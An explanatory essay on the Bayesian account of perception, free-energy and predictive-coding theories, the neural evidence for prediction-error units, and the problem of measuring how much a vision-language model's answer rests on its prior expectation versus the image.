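# Can the Bayesian account of perception measure how much a neural network relies on prior expectation or current evidence?

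## Perception as inference, and the parts of a language model

The Bayesian account of perception, a theory from psychology and neuroscience, holds that perception is an inference in which the brain combines what it expected with what the senses currently deliver, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Similarly, a trained neural network that answers a question about a photograph draws on both what it learned in training and the photograph, and its users would often like to know how much each contributed.

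In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) introduce their experiments with a picture of a pirate who has an eagle on his shoulder. They tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Pirates in stories keep parrots, so a model asked what sits on this pirate's shoulder may answer "parrot". (One model they tested, LLaVA-NeXT, favoured the eagle until they turned the bird grey.) The answer is equally fluent whether the model made nothing of the bird in the picture or registered an eagle but expectation outweighed it, so a user who reads "parrot" cannot tell which happened.

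### From Helmholtz to the Bayesian brain

The comparison between perceiving and inferring goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist who coined the phrase "unconscious inference" in the 1860s. Helmholtz, in *The Facts of Perception*, a speech of 1878, laid it out as a syllogism. Past experience supplies the major premise, a general rule, and a fresh sense impression supplies the minor premise, the case to which the rule applies. The inference is unconscious because the experiences behind the rule have long since faded from memory and the perceiver never puts the rule into words. A blow to the eyeball fits the pattern. It excites the optic nerve, light has almost always been the cause of such excitation before, and so the person sees a flash. (By 1878 Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase, because Schopenhauer's followers used the same one for an idea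 that Helmholtz thought obscure and unjustified.)

Perception needs inference because the same sensory input can have many causes. Harkness and Keshava (2017), in *Moving from the What to the How and Where*, borrow an example from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy in which a real bicycle, a poster of a bicycle and a swarm of bees flying in the shape of one could all produce the same image on the retina. The image fits all three causes equally well, so only expectation can explain why nearly everyone would see a real bicycle outside a train station.

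The modern version of the idea replaces Helmholtz's premises with probabilities. In *The Bayesian brain*, Knill and Pouget (2004) named the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", according to which the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions and not just as single best guesses. Their case rested on behaviour, and they found experiments on combining the senses most persuasive. In one, Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge height by sight and touch together. When Ernst and Banks added noise to the visual display, people's judgements shifted towards what they felt, about as far as an ideal statistical observer's would. Knill and Pouget called the neurophysiological data, however, "almost non-existent".

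In their review *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) accepted that people and animals take uncertainty into account when they decide, but found too little behavioural evidence that the brain carries probabilities through every stage of perception. They also noted that the best response is a function of the input, so a system can learn to produce it directly, without computing any probabilities. This applies to any system with inputs and outputs, so answers that fit Bayes' rule are weaker evidence than they might seem that a system holds an expectation and an observation separately.

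### Bayes' rule, in probabilities and in log-odds

Bayes' rule is the theorem behind all this. For a hypothesis H about the world and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), combines the two. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses, and serves only to make the posteriors add up to one.

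When two hypotheses compete, P(E) cancels out of their ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log [P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + log [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds. On the right, the first term is the prior's contribution and the second is the evidence's. The sign of a value shows which hypothesis it favors, and zero favors neither.

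Suppose that, in the pirate example, a system gives a parrot 20 times the prior probability of an eagle, and the picture is 50 times as probable if the bird is an eagle as it is if the bird is a parrot. In natural logarithms, with positive values favouring the eagle, the prior contributes −3.0 and the picture +3.9. The sum is +0.9, which gives the eagle a probability of about 0.71. If the picture is blurred until it is only 5 times as probable under "eagle", the evidence term falls to +1.6, the sum becomes −1.4, and the probability of a parrot is 0.8. A system that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would then give the wrong answer, even though the picture moved it towards the right one.

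### The Gaussian case and precision

For a continuous quantity such as distance or speed, the prior and the likelihood are curves, and the standard example makes both of them Gaussian (bell-shaped). Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 4, and one observation of 5 whose noise has variance 1. Multiplying the two curves adds their exponents, and the result is another bell curve:

−x²/8 − (x − 5)²/2 = −(x − 4)²/1.6 + constant

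Each denominator is twice a variance, so the posterior has mean 4 and variance 0.8.

Precision, the inverse of variance, explains why the answer lands at 4. The prior has precision 1/4 = 0.25 and the observation has precision 1. Precisions add, so the posterior has precision 1.25, and 1/1.25 = 0.8 is its variance. The posterior mean is an average of 0 and 5 in which each value's weight is its share of the total precision. That share is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for the prior and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the evidence, and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. (The weight of the evidence equals the posterior variance only because the observation's variance happens to be 1.)

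If the observation is still 5 but noisier, it gets less weight. With a variance of 4, the two weights are equal and the posterior mean is 2.5. With a variance of 16, the prior has weight 0.8 and the mean drops to 1. In practice, the weights depend on the precision that the perceiver assigns, which may be wrong. Harkness and Keshava describe precision as an estimate of how trustworthy the input is, which has to vary with the setting because, for instance, fog makes sight less reliable.

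Researchers can also use this arithmetic to infer the weights from behaviour. In *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, people estimated where a ball had ended up after they aimed it at a target. The analysis took the target as the mean of their prior and the ball's true position as the mean of their evidence. On that model, someone whose estimate falls a fifth of the way from the ball to the target gave the prior a weight of 0.2. The method works because the experimenters knew both positions and assumed that the curves were Gaussian.

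### An illusion from a strong prior

In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a face mask curves away from the viewer but, from far enough back, looks like an ordinary face that sticks out. This happens even to someone with both eyes open who has accurate depth information. The usual Bayesian explanation is that hollow faces are so improbable that the prior against them outweighs the depth cues.

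If that is right, weakening the depth cues should strengthen the illusion, and Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, found that it does. They measured the distance at which a person's perception flips between a normal face and a hollow one. In a follow-up experiment with twelve people, perception flipped at about 1.52 metres under normal viewing. With pinhole glasses, which remove most of the focus blur that carries information about depth, people had to come within 1.07 metres before they saw the hollow face. Tinted glasses that let through about as little light made no significant difference, so dimness was not the cause.

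The experiment does not settle what the prior is about, and *The turn of the dice* sets out two proposals. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist, attributed the illusion to a lifetime of seeing convex faces. People see an upright hollow face as convex more readily than an upside-down one, which fits his view. Hill and Bruce proposed a general bias towards convex shapes, because hollow moulds of most other objects look convex too.

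Inputs like the mask also help distinguish a brain that infers from one that faithfully records its input. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, points out that the two look the same to an experimenter when every interpretation is equally probable beforehand. Telling them apart takes ambiguous inputs and a strong, uneven prior. The same is true of neural networks, so researchers test them with inputs such as a pirate with an eagle instead of the expected parrot.

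### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and its basic training task, next-token prediction, is to predict which token follows those so far. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Many vision-language models similarly turn an image into a series of vectors, which they place in the sequence next to the text vectors.

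A language model's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

A transformer processes its vectors in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer typically has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores the positions it can draw on for relevance and brings in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. For example, at the position where the model must give its answer, one head might bring in information from the part of the image that shows the bird, and another from the word "pirate".

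Each block adds its output to the vector it works on, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as a shared representation that the blocks read from and write back into. Looking for prior and evidence inside a transformer is appealing largely because both must end up in the same vector through additions that a researcher can record. But these additions aren't labeled as prior or evidence, and one block's output can mix information from the image with associations from training.

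At the end of the stack the network turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In a ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

log [P("eagle") / P("parrot")] = logit of "eagle" − logit of "parrot"

So the difference between two logits is a log-odds, the scale on which Bayes' rule adds prior and evidence. Vankadaru and DuTell use this difference as their main measurement. The scale is convenient, but it applies to every network with a softmax output, whatever the computation underneath, so it doesn't show that the network computed its output by adding a prior to evidence.

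### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a linear formula that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. To fit one, a researcher collects residual-stream vectors from many inputs, labels each with the quantity (say, whether the picture shows an eagle), and fits w · h + b to predict the label from the vector h. If the formula also works on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a simple form, though later layers may not use it.

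Patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two versions of an input, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Vankadaru and DuTell run a model on the colour picture and overwrite part of its residual stream with activations from a greyscale copy. If the preference for "eagle" falls as far as it does when the model is given the greyscale picture, then the colour's contribution passed through the overwritten part. The result depends on the choice of the two inputs, the size of the patched region and the measure of behaviour, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns.

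A steering vector v is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Many of the studies surveyed in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) first find a direction with a probe or a causal test and then steer with it. If steering works, the output is sensitive to that direction, but the model's activations may never move far along it on ordinary inputs.

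In-context learning needs no access to activations. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, the model continues the pattern for a new word even though its weights have not changed. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that traces part of this ability to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

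### Two meanings of "prior"

Researchers use the word "prior" for two things that a transformer keeps in different places. The first is what training has stored in the weights, such as the association between pirates and parrots. The narrower term "parametric knowledge" refers to what a model can answer without a supporting document or image. The second is the model's expectation just before a given piece of evidence arrives, which can depend heavily on the prompt.

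Both uses are legitimate, because in Bayes' rule a prior is defined by its place in the calculation. When evidence comes in two steps, the posterior from the first step is the prior for the second:

P(H | E₁, E₂) ∝ P(E₂ | H, E₁) × P(H | E₁)

The first ten examples in a prompt belong to the prior if the question is what an eleventh adds, even though they are part of the input, but they are evidence if the question is what all eleven add to what the model learned in training.

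The pirate picture involves both meanings. Vankadaru and DuTell measure the prior by giving a model the text without the image. That text is itself input that mentions a pirate, and the weights supply the link from pirates to parrots. Without the word "pirate", the expectation of a parrot would presumably be much weaker, even with the same weights.

Research on human perception draws a similar distinction. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, separate structural expectations, which people build up over a lifetime and apply everywhere, from contextual ones, which belong to a particular situation. In their speech example, which applies almost unchanged to language models, a listener expects some words because they are common in the language and others because of the sentence so far. In people, contextual expectations can become structural. A visitor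 to Britain learns to check for traffic on the other side of the road, and after thousands of crossings may look the wrong way back home. The two kinds are more firmly separated in an ordinary transformer, because a prompt doesn't change its weights. What the model picks up from one prompt is gone in the next unless someone trains it further or supplies the text again.

### When to trust an answer

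Relying on a prior can make estimates more accurate. In the Gaussian example, an estimate from the observation alone has an expected squared error of 1, and combining the observation with the prior reduces this to 0.8. The gain depends on the prior accurately describing the cases that actually occur, and the prior is often least accurate for the cases people most want a model to detect. Vankadaru and DuTell give the examples of an abnormal finding in a medical scan and an unusual obstacle on the road.

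Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on expectation. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a model that always answers "no tumour" from expectation is right 99% of the time without using the scans. A doctor who knew this would give its answers no weight, but might give considerable weight to the same answers from a model that had used the scans.

How to check an answer also depends on its source. If the image was too blurred to outweigh a reasonable prior, a sharper image may help. Asking a second model helps less when both models learned from similar text, because both can answer "parrot" from the same expectation without using the bird in the picture.

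## How free energy and predictive coding weigh expectation against evidence

Bayes' rule specifies the posterior but not how a brain could compute it. The main obstacle is P(E), which requires summing over every cause that could have produced the input. The pirate example had two causes, but ordinary scenes have far too many to list. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, adds that when the input depends on its cause in a non-linear way, the posterior may have no standard shape, in which case a mean and a variance are not enough to describe it.

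Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed that the brain avoids both problems by approximating. In his account, the brain holds a simple distribution over causes and keeps adjusting it to lower a quantity called variational free energy, which can be calculated without P(E).

### Deriving free energy

Write x for the state of the world, y for the input, and q(x) for the approximate posterior, meaning the probabilities that the system currently gives to the possible states. The system also needs a generative model, P(x, y), which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Free energy compares the two:

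F = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / P(x, y)]

The sum runs over all states x. (For continuous quantities it becomes an integral.) Now split the joint probability into P(x | y) × P(y). Because P(y) is the same for every x, it comes out of the sum:

F = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / P(x | y)] − log P(y)

The sum that remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, here the approximate posterior and the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The other term, −log P(y), is usually called surprise, and it is larger the less probable the input is under the model. Free energy is therefore always at least as large as surprise. Surprise is fixed once the input has arrived, so changing q can lower F only by reducing the divergence. By lowering F in this way, a system can approach the true posterior without computing it.

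### Complexity and accuracy

The joint probability also splits the other way, into P(y | x) × P(x), which gives

F = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / P(x)] − Σ q(x) log P(y | x)

The first sum is the complexity, the distance of the approximate posterior q from the prior. The second is the accuracy, which is high when the believed causes make the input probable. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and both can be computed from the prior, the likelihood and q.

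In the pirate example, suppose that the picture has a probability of 0.5 if the bird is an eagle and 0.01 if it is a parrot, which is the same 50-to-1 ratio as before. The prior again favours the parrot by 20 to 1. Three possible beliefs then compare as follows, in natural logarithms:

| Probability given to the eagle | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the prior) | 0 | −4.4 | 4.4 |
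| 0.71 (the exact posterior) | 1.6 | −1.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 (certainty) | 3.0 | −0.7 | 3.7 |

Keeping the prior unchanged adds no complexity but explains the picture poorly. Becoming certain explains it best, but the extra complexity outweighs the gain in accuracy. The exact posterior has the lowest free energy, which equals the surprise.

Complexity is zero when a belief stays at the prior and grows as the belief moves away from it. How far the belief moves depends on both the strength of the evidence and where the belief started. Complexity is 1.6 with the sharp picture and 0.15 with the blurred picture, which favoured the eagle by only 5 to 1. If a sharp picture had favoured the parrot by 50 to 1, the evidence would have been just as strong, but complexity would have been only 0.04 because the system already expected a parrot. A low value can therefore mean either weak evidence or strong evidence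 for something the system already believed.

### Predictive coding on the Gaussian example

Predictive coding is one procedure for lowering free energy. Take the earlier Gaussian case, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 4 and an observation of 5 whose noise has variance 1. Let the approximate posterior be a bell curve of fixed width centred on m, so that m is the only thing left to adjust. Apart from a constant,

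F = m²/8 + (5 − m)²/2

To go downhill on F, the system changes m at a rate proportional to

−dF/dm = (5 − m)/1 − m/4

Both terms are prediction errors divided by a variance, or equivalently, multiplied by a precision. The gap between the observation and the current guess, 5 − m, raises m. The gap between the guess and the prior mean, here m, lowers it, with a quarter of the effect per unit.

The guess m starts at the prior mean, 0, where the observation pulls with a force of 5 and the prior with none, so m rises. If each step moves m by a fifth of the net pull, the guess goes to 1, then 1.75, then 2.31, and every step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 4. At m = 4 the opposing pulls are equal, (5 − 4)/1 = 1 and 4/4 = 1, so m stops at the same posterior mean that came from multiplying the two curves. Both weighted errors still equal 1, so units that carry them would stay active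 for as long as the prior and the observation disagree.

How strongly an input pulls the estimate depends on more than its variance, as an example from Bogacz shows. An animal expects food items about 3 units across and judges their size from reflected light, whose average intensity is the square of the size. It sees an intensity of 2, which by itself suggests a size of about 1.4. The expected size and the light intensity both have a variance of 1, yet the estimate settles near 1.6, well below the midpoint of 2.2. Because of the squaring, intensity changes quickly with size, so a variance of 1 in intensity corresponds to a narrower range of sizes.

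A very small circuit could carry out this descent. In Bogacz's version, one node holds the current guess, two others hold the weighted errors, and each uses only the signals that reach it. Connection strengths encode the prior mean and the variances, and change slowly. The nodes' activity encodes the guess and the errors, and changes with every input. Learning follows the same gradient. After each input, the prior mean shifts slightly towards the latest estimate, so over time it settles near the average of past estimates.

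### From one guess to a hierarchy

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a model of visual cortex on these lines in 1999, with several stacked levels. Each level estimates what is in the image and sends predictions to the level below. The lower level sends back only the part of its activity that the prediction missed, and the higher level uses this error to revise its estimates. A level's estimate is thus evidence for the level above and a source of prior expectation for the level below.

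Rao and Ballard used the model to explain endstopping, in which some neurons in visual cortex respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond the small region of the image that they cover. On this account, the neurons signal prediction error. An edge in a natural image usually continues from one spot into the next, so higher levels predict long bars well and short ones badly. In the simulation, 28 of 32 error units showed endstopping, and only 5 still did after Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from higher levels.

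Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, extended the idea to responses to stimuli anywhere in cortex. He proposed that these responses are passing expressions of prediction error, which fade as the hierarchy settles on the most likely cause. The theory draws support from the anatomy of connections between cortical areas. These usually run in both directions, and the backward ones are more numerous and more diffuse, which would suit them to carrying context. By 2010 Friston had extended the account to action, because an organism can also lower free energy by changing its input, for instance by moving so that it senses what it expected.

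In the theory, attending to something means raising the precision of errors about it, which amplifies them. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?*, apply this to an experiment in which people count passes between basketball players in white and fail to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. A gorilla on a basketball court ought to cause a very large prediction error. The theory can explain why people miss it if the counting task lowers the precision of black features so much that the error has almost no effect.

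### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this theory often run together three claims:

- Perception is approximately Bayesian.
- The brain minimises free energy.
- Cortex contains distinct units for predictions and for prediction errors.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. The experiments on combining sight and touch support approximately Bayesian perception, but as Koblinger and colleagues noted, a system can learn to give the right response directly. Minimising free energy does not require error units. Engineers train the variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, by lowering this same quantity, and the trained network produces its approximate posterior in a single pass without error units. Neurons that signal differences need not belong to a Bayesian system either, since a retina that removes the predictable part of an image saves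 capacity whether or not anything downstream infers causes.

The claim about cortical units is the most specific of the three and the easiest to test with electrodes.

### Looking for error neurons in cortex

According to predictive coding, a predictable stimulus should quiet only the error neurons, because other neurons must maintain the current estimate to generate predictions. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes the idea that the whole cortex should go silent as a common misconception. A neuron that keeps firing at a predictable image therefore does not by itself refute the theory.

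A reduced neural response is also weak evidence for predictive coding, because neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus simply through use. In a standard "oddball" experiment, a rare sound among many repeats of a common one evokes a larger response, which could be a prediction error or just the response of neurons that haven't been active recently. The review *How (not) to study deviance sensitivity and predictive coding in auditory cortex* discusses how to separate the two.

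One design that tries to do so uses sequences of images. An animal repeatedly sees three identical images and then a different one, xxxY, until the final Y is entirely predictable. The Y is still a "local" oddball because it differs from the images just before it. Then the experimenters show xxxX. The final X repeats the images before it but is a "global" oddball because it breaks the learned pattern. A neuron that signals broken expectations should respond to the global oddball but respond little to the local one.

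Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, recorded from many visual areas in mice and monkeys with this kind of design. Global oddballs evoked responses only in higher, more cognitive areas, and not in early or middle sensory cortex. More than half of all neurons responded mainly to the predictable local oddballs, including neurons in higher areas that should have seen them coming. When the researchers used light to manipulate interneurons, they found no evidence that cortex subtracts predictions from input. The error signals they did find had the signature of feedback, whereas predictive coding sends errors forward. (An earlier version of the work, *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, described the local oddball responses as largely in line with predictive coding.)

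A January 2026 preprint, *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*, complicates the result for early visual cortex. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of cortex, learned the pattern AAAA–B within ten repetitions. They responded strongly when a new image, C, replaced B, and this response depended on feedback from a higher area, the anterior cingulate. But they responded weakly when another A replaced B, even though this broke the pattern just as much. Adaptation to the repeated A may have hidden the error. Global oddballs in the Westerberg study were also repeats, so adaptation could have hidden the error there too. That would help explain why early visual cortex showed no error response, but not the missing subtraction.

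Leaving an image out avoids the problem of repetition, because neurons have no image to adapt to. If visual cortex predicts the next image, its absence should produce an error. Nitzan and Buzsáki (2025), in *Diversity of omission responses to visual images across brain-wide regions*, analysed recordings from mice watching for changes in a series of images, some of which the experimenters omitted. Neurons in visual cortex showed no discernible spiking response to the omissions.

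Other experiments do find neurons that respond to something missing. When a mouse is running and the experimenter suddenly freezes the scene moving past it, certain neurons in the upper layers of visual cortex fire. Others fire when the scene moves while the mouse is standing still. In *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026) treat the first group as negative prediction-error neurons and the second as positive ones. They measured how these neurons and neurons in the deeper layer 5, which in the theory would hold the internal representation, influence one another. The influences fitted neither the hierarchical version of predictive processing nor a non-hierarchical alternative. So there is decent evidence that some neurons behave like error units when a movement has unexpected visual effects, but much less evidence that they are connected in the way predictive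 coding proposes.

Most of this work uses simple stimuli repeated many times, which may encourage a brain to predict when it otherwise would not. Heilbron and de Lange (2026), in *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex*, used natural images instead. They used a generative network to estimate how predictable each image patch was, then compared the estimates with neural responses. As their title indicates, they found prediction of higher-level features. This supports the idea that expectations shape sensory responses, which is broader than the claim that error units subtract predictions from input. Experiments that decode a mouse's expectation from activity across its brain also support only the broader idea, since an expectation can be present without error units to use it.

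*Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of where the literature stands. Ten language models scored 31 papers on three hypotheses, with positive scores meaning agreement. For local oddballs, the average was 0.51 for errors that travel forward, 0.46 for suppression of predictable input and 0.31 for prediction errors throughout the brain. All three averages were lower for global oddballs, where the expected stimulus differs from the recent ones. These averages deserve little weight, because the 31 papers include influential theoretical ones, and a theory paper's agreement with its own hypotheses is not evidence for them. The drop for global oddballs is more interesting because they are the more demanding test.

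### Words that seem to appear before anyone hears them

In language research, the most direct evidence for prediction seemed to come from brain activity just before a word is heard. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to speech. They represented each word as a vector from a language model and fitted a regression from that vector to brain activity. The regression predicted the activity better than chance up to two seconds before the word began, and it was more accurate for predictable words. One would expect both results if listeners' brains activate a word before hearing it.

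Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found a simpler explanation. They reproduced both results in magnetic brain recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain activity with the vectors of the words being spoken at each moment and, in a separate test, with the sound of the speech. Neither can predict anything, yet both supposed signs of prediction appeared again.

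A word's vector can predict brain activity from before the word is heard because neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" contains information about the previous word, and therefore about its sound and the brain's response to it. The regression can use this link even if the listener's brain represents only what it is hearing now. Even random vectors, which identify a word but contain nothing about its meaning, predicted this earlier activity.

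Schönmann and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by dropping every word pair that occurs more than once, or by subtracting from each vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict. Neither method removed the effect from the sound recordings. A second dataset, from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech, supports the same conclusion, because the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain recordings and the audio.

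None of this rules out that the brain predicts words. Schönmann and colleagues accept the large body of evidence that people's responses after a word depend on how predictable it was. For activity before the word, they suggest a stricter test, in which the brain recordings would have to do better than the stimulus alone. Their own magnetic recordings did not pass it, but such recordings are noisy, and electrodes on the brain might do better. In the published reviews of *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, one reviewer thought the question was still not completely settled. In *Language Models*, a commentary on the study, Antonello calls the effect a "mirage" and argues that such methods need experiments that intervene on the brain.

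A researcher who fits a linear probe to a language model's activations can make the same mistake. The probe may recover the next word from activations that represent only the current word, because the current word makes the next one likely.

### Can any result count against the theory?

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis published *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, a critique of Bayesian theories in general. They argued that these theories have so many adjustable parts, including the prior and the likelihood, that a theorist can often choose them after seeing the data and make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the Gaussian example, any estimate between 0 and 5 fits some ratio of the two precisions, so a theorist who sets the precisions after seeing the estimate can account for any value in that range.

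The charge also applies to predictive coding, through the same parameter. In the simplest version of the theory, an expected stimulus should evoke a smaller response than an unexpected one. Some experiments find the opposite, and a defender can reply that attention had raised the precision of the expected stimulus. Bowman and colleagues used a small simulation to test whether this defence can explain either result. With precision at zero, the unexpected stimulus evoked the larger response. When they raised the precision of the expected stimulus far enough, it evoked the larger response instead, as critics had feared.

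With the reversal, the simulated response also peaked earlier and shifted to higher frequencies, because higher precision makes a neuron in the simulation respond faster as well as more strongly. Recruiting more neurons would make a response larger without making it earlier. Bowman and colleagues conclude that if an expected stimulus evokes a larger response that comes no sooner, precision cannot explain it and the result counts against predictive coding. They also suggest a test based on attention. If sensory noise and attention both act through precision, attention should help less as the stimulus becomes clearer, until it makes no difference.

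The validity of these tests depends on the link between precision and speed that Bowman and colleagues built into their model. Someone could propose a version of predictive coding without that link, but it would need some other testable consequence.

Friston and other defenders reply more generally that the free-energy principle is a mathematical framework and was never meant to be refuted by a single experiment. Experiments test process models, which specify what the units compute and how they connect. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, examine one such implementation to identify the assumptions it needs. The reply is reasonable, but if no recording can count against the principle, none can count in its favour either, and the success of a process model supports only that model. Recordings can count against a process model. The hierarchical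 model that Vasilevskaya and Keller tested implied a particular pattern of influence between two layers of cortex, and they did not find it.

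## What the share of the prior can mean, and why one answer cannot reveal it

The complaint that a theorist can fit almost any behaviour by choosing the prior afterwards applies even more strongly to neural networks, because nobody wrote down a network's prior or likelihood. Anyone who asks how much of an answer came from the prior must also decide which quantity to measure, because Bayes' rule allows several, and they can give different results for the same belief.

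### Five measures of one belief

We can compare five of the possible meanings of the prior's share using the earlier Gaussian example, which had a prior with mean 0 and variance 4, an observation of 5 with variance 1, and a posterior with mean 4 and variance 0.8.

- The precision share is the prior's precision divided by the total precision, here 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.
- The shift is the distance from the prior mean to the posterior mean, here 4.
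- The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which appears in free energy as complexity. For bell curves it is ½ [v/v₀ + (m − m₀)²/v₀ − 1 − ln(v/v₀)], where m and v are the posterior's mean and variance and m₀ and v₀ are the prior's. Here it comes to ½ (0.2 + 4 − 1 + 1.61) = 2.40 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.
- The log-odds contribution is the prior's term in the sum for two chosen hypotheses. If these are that the quantity is 4 and that it is 0, the prior contributes −2 and the observation +12.
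- The belief weight is the number of new observations that a belief is worth. This prior has a quarter of the precision of one observation, so it is worth 0.25 observations.

Now suppose that the observation had been 0, exactly what the prior predicted, with the same noise.

| Measure | Observation of 5 | Observation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision share of the prior | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shift of the estimate | 4 | 0 |
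| Divergence of posterior from prior | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Log-odds of 4 against 0, from the prior and the observation | −2 and +12 | −2 and −8 |
| Weight of the prior, in observations | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The evidence has a weight of 0.8 in both columns, but in the second the estimate does not move. The divergence there is above zero only because the variance of the belief has fallen from 4 to 0.8. The blog post *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) describes how statisticians have used divergence to measure how much someone learns from data. But a small shift in the estimate or a small divergence, like the low complexity in the pirate example, can also mean that the evidence confirmed what the system already believed.

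The log-odds contribution has a different weakness: it depends on which two hypotheses are compared. With the observation of 5, comparing 4 with 0 makes the observation's term six times the size of the prior's. Comparing 4 with 5 gives +1.1 from the prior and −0.5 from the observation, so the prior's term is now larger, although the belief is the same. The choice of pair is natural when a question has two plausible answers, such as parrot or eagle, but it is up to the researcher when the question is open.

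### The same answer from different beliefs

Suppose a system's log-odds for an eagle against a parrot are +2, a probability of 0.88. The prior may have contributed +3 and the picture −1, in which case the picture counted against the eagle and the system would have been more confident without it, at 0.95. Or the prior may have contributed 0 and the picture +2, and the answer rests entirely on the picture. Both combinations give the same output, even if the system is well calibrated and is right in 88% of the cases where it gives this probability.

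An answer also does not show how firmly the system holds it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. An observer with a uniform prior starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, this observer should predict heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gets 2/4, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty gets 21/42, so both predict 0.5. After one more head, the first predicts 3/5 = 0.60 and the second only 22/43 ≈ 0.51.

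This difference provides a way to measure belief weight. Suppose that m more tosses bring j more heads. The observer then expects heads with probability (k + j + 1)/(n + m + 2), so old and new tosses count in the ratio n to m. Li and colleagues give a system beliefs based on various proportions of heads, follow each with m new tosses, also in varying proportions, and fit a linear formula to the final predictions. If a is the slope on the old proportion and S the slope on the new one, the belief weight is m × a/S. For an ideal observer with 40 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 40/58 and 16/58, and the weight comes out at 40. A system that reports every probability too close to 0.5 shrinks both slopes by the same factor, which leaves the weight unchanged. (In the language models that Li and colleagues tested, the weight often differed from the number of tosses.)

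### Trading the prior for a cost or a likelihood

Collecting more answers of the same kind may not reveal the prior's share either. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, examine when researchers can recover a prior from behaviour. In the models they study, a person chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. To calculate a response's expected loss, one multiplies the prior, the likelihood and the loss for each possible state of the world and adds up the results. Because only the product affects the choice, multiplying the prior by any positive function of the state and dividing the loss by the same function leaves every decision unchanged.

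In the pirate example, one system might consider a parrot 20 times as likely as an eagle and treat both mistakes as equally bad. Another might consider the two birds equally likely but treat missing a parrot as 20 times as bad as missing an eagle. If a picture favours the eagle by 50 to 1, both answer "eagle", because 50 is more than 20. If it favours the eagle by only 5 to 1, both answer "parrot". Their answers are the same for every picture, although only the first system has a prior that favours parrots. Their probabilities would differ, however. For the 50 to 1 picture, the first system gives the eagle a probability of 0.71 and the second gives it 0.98.

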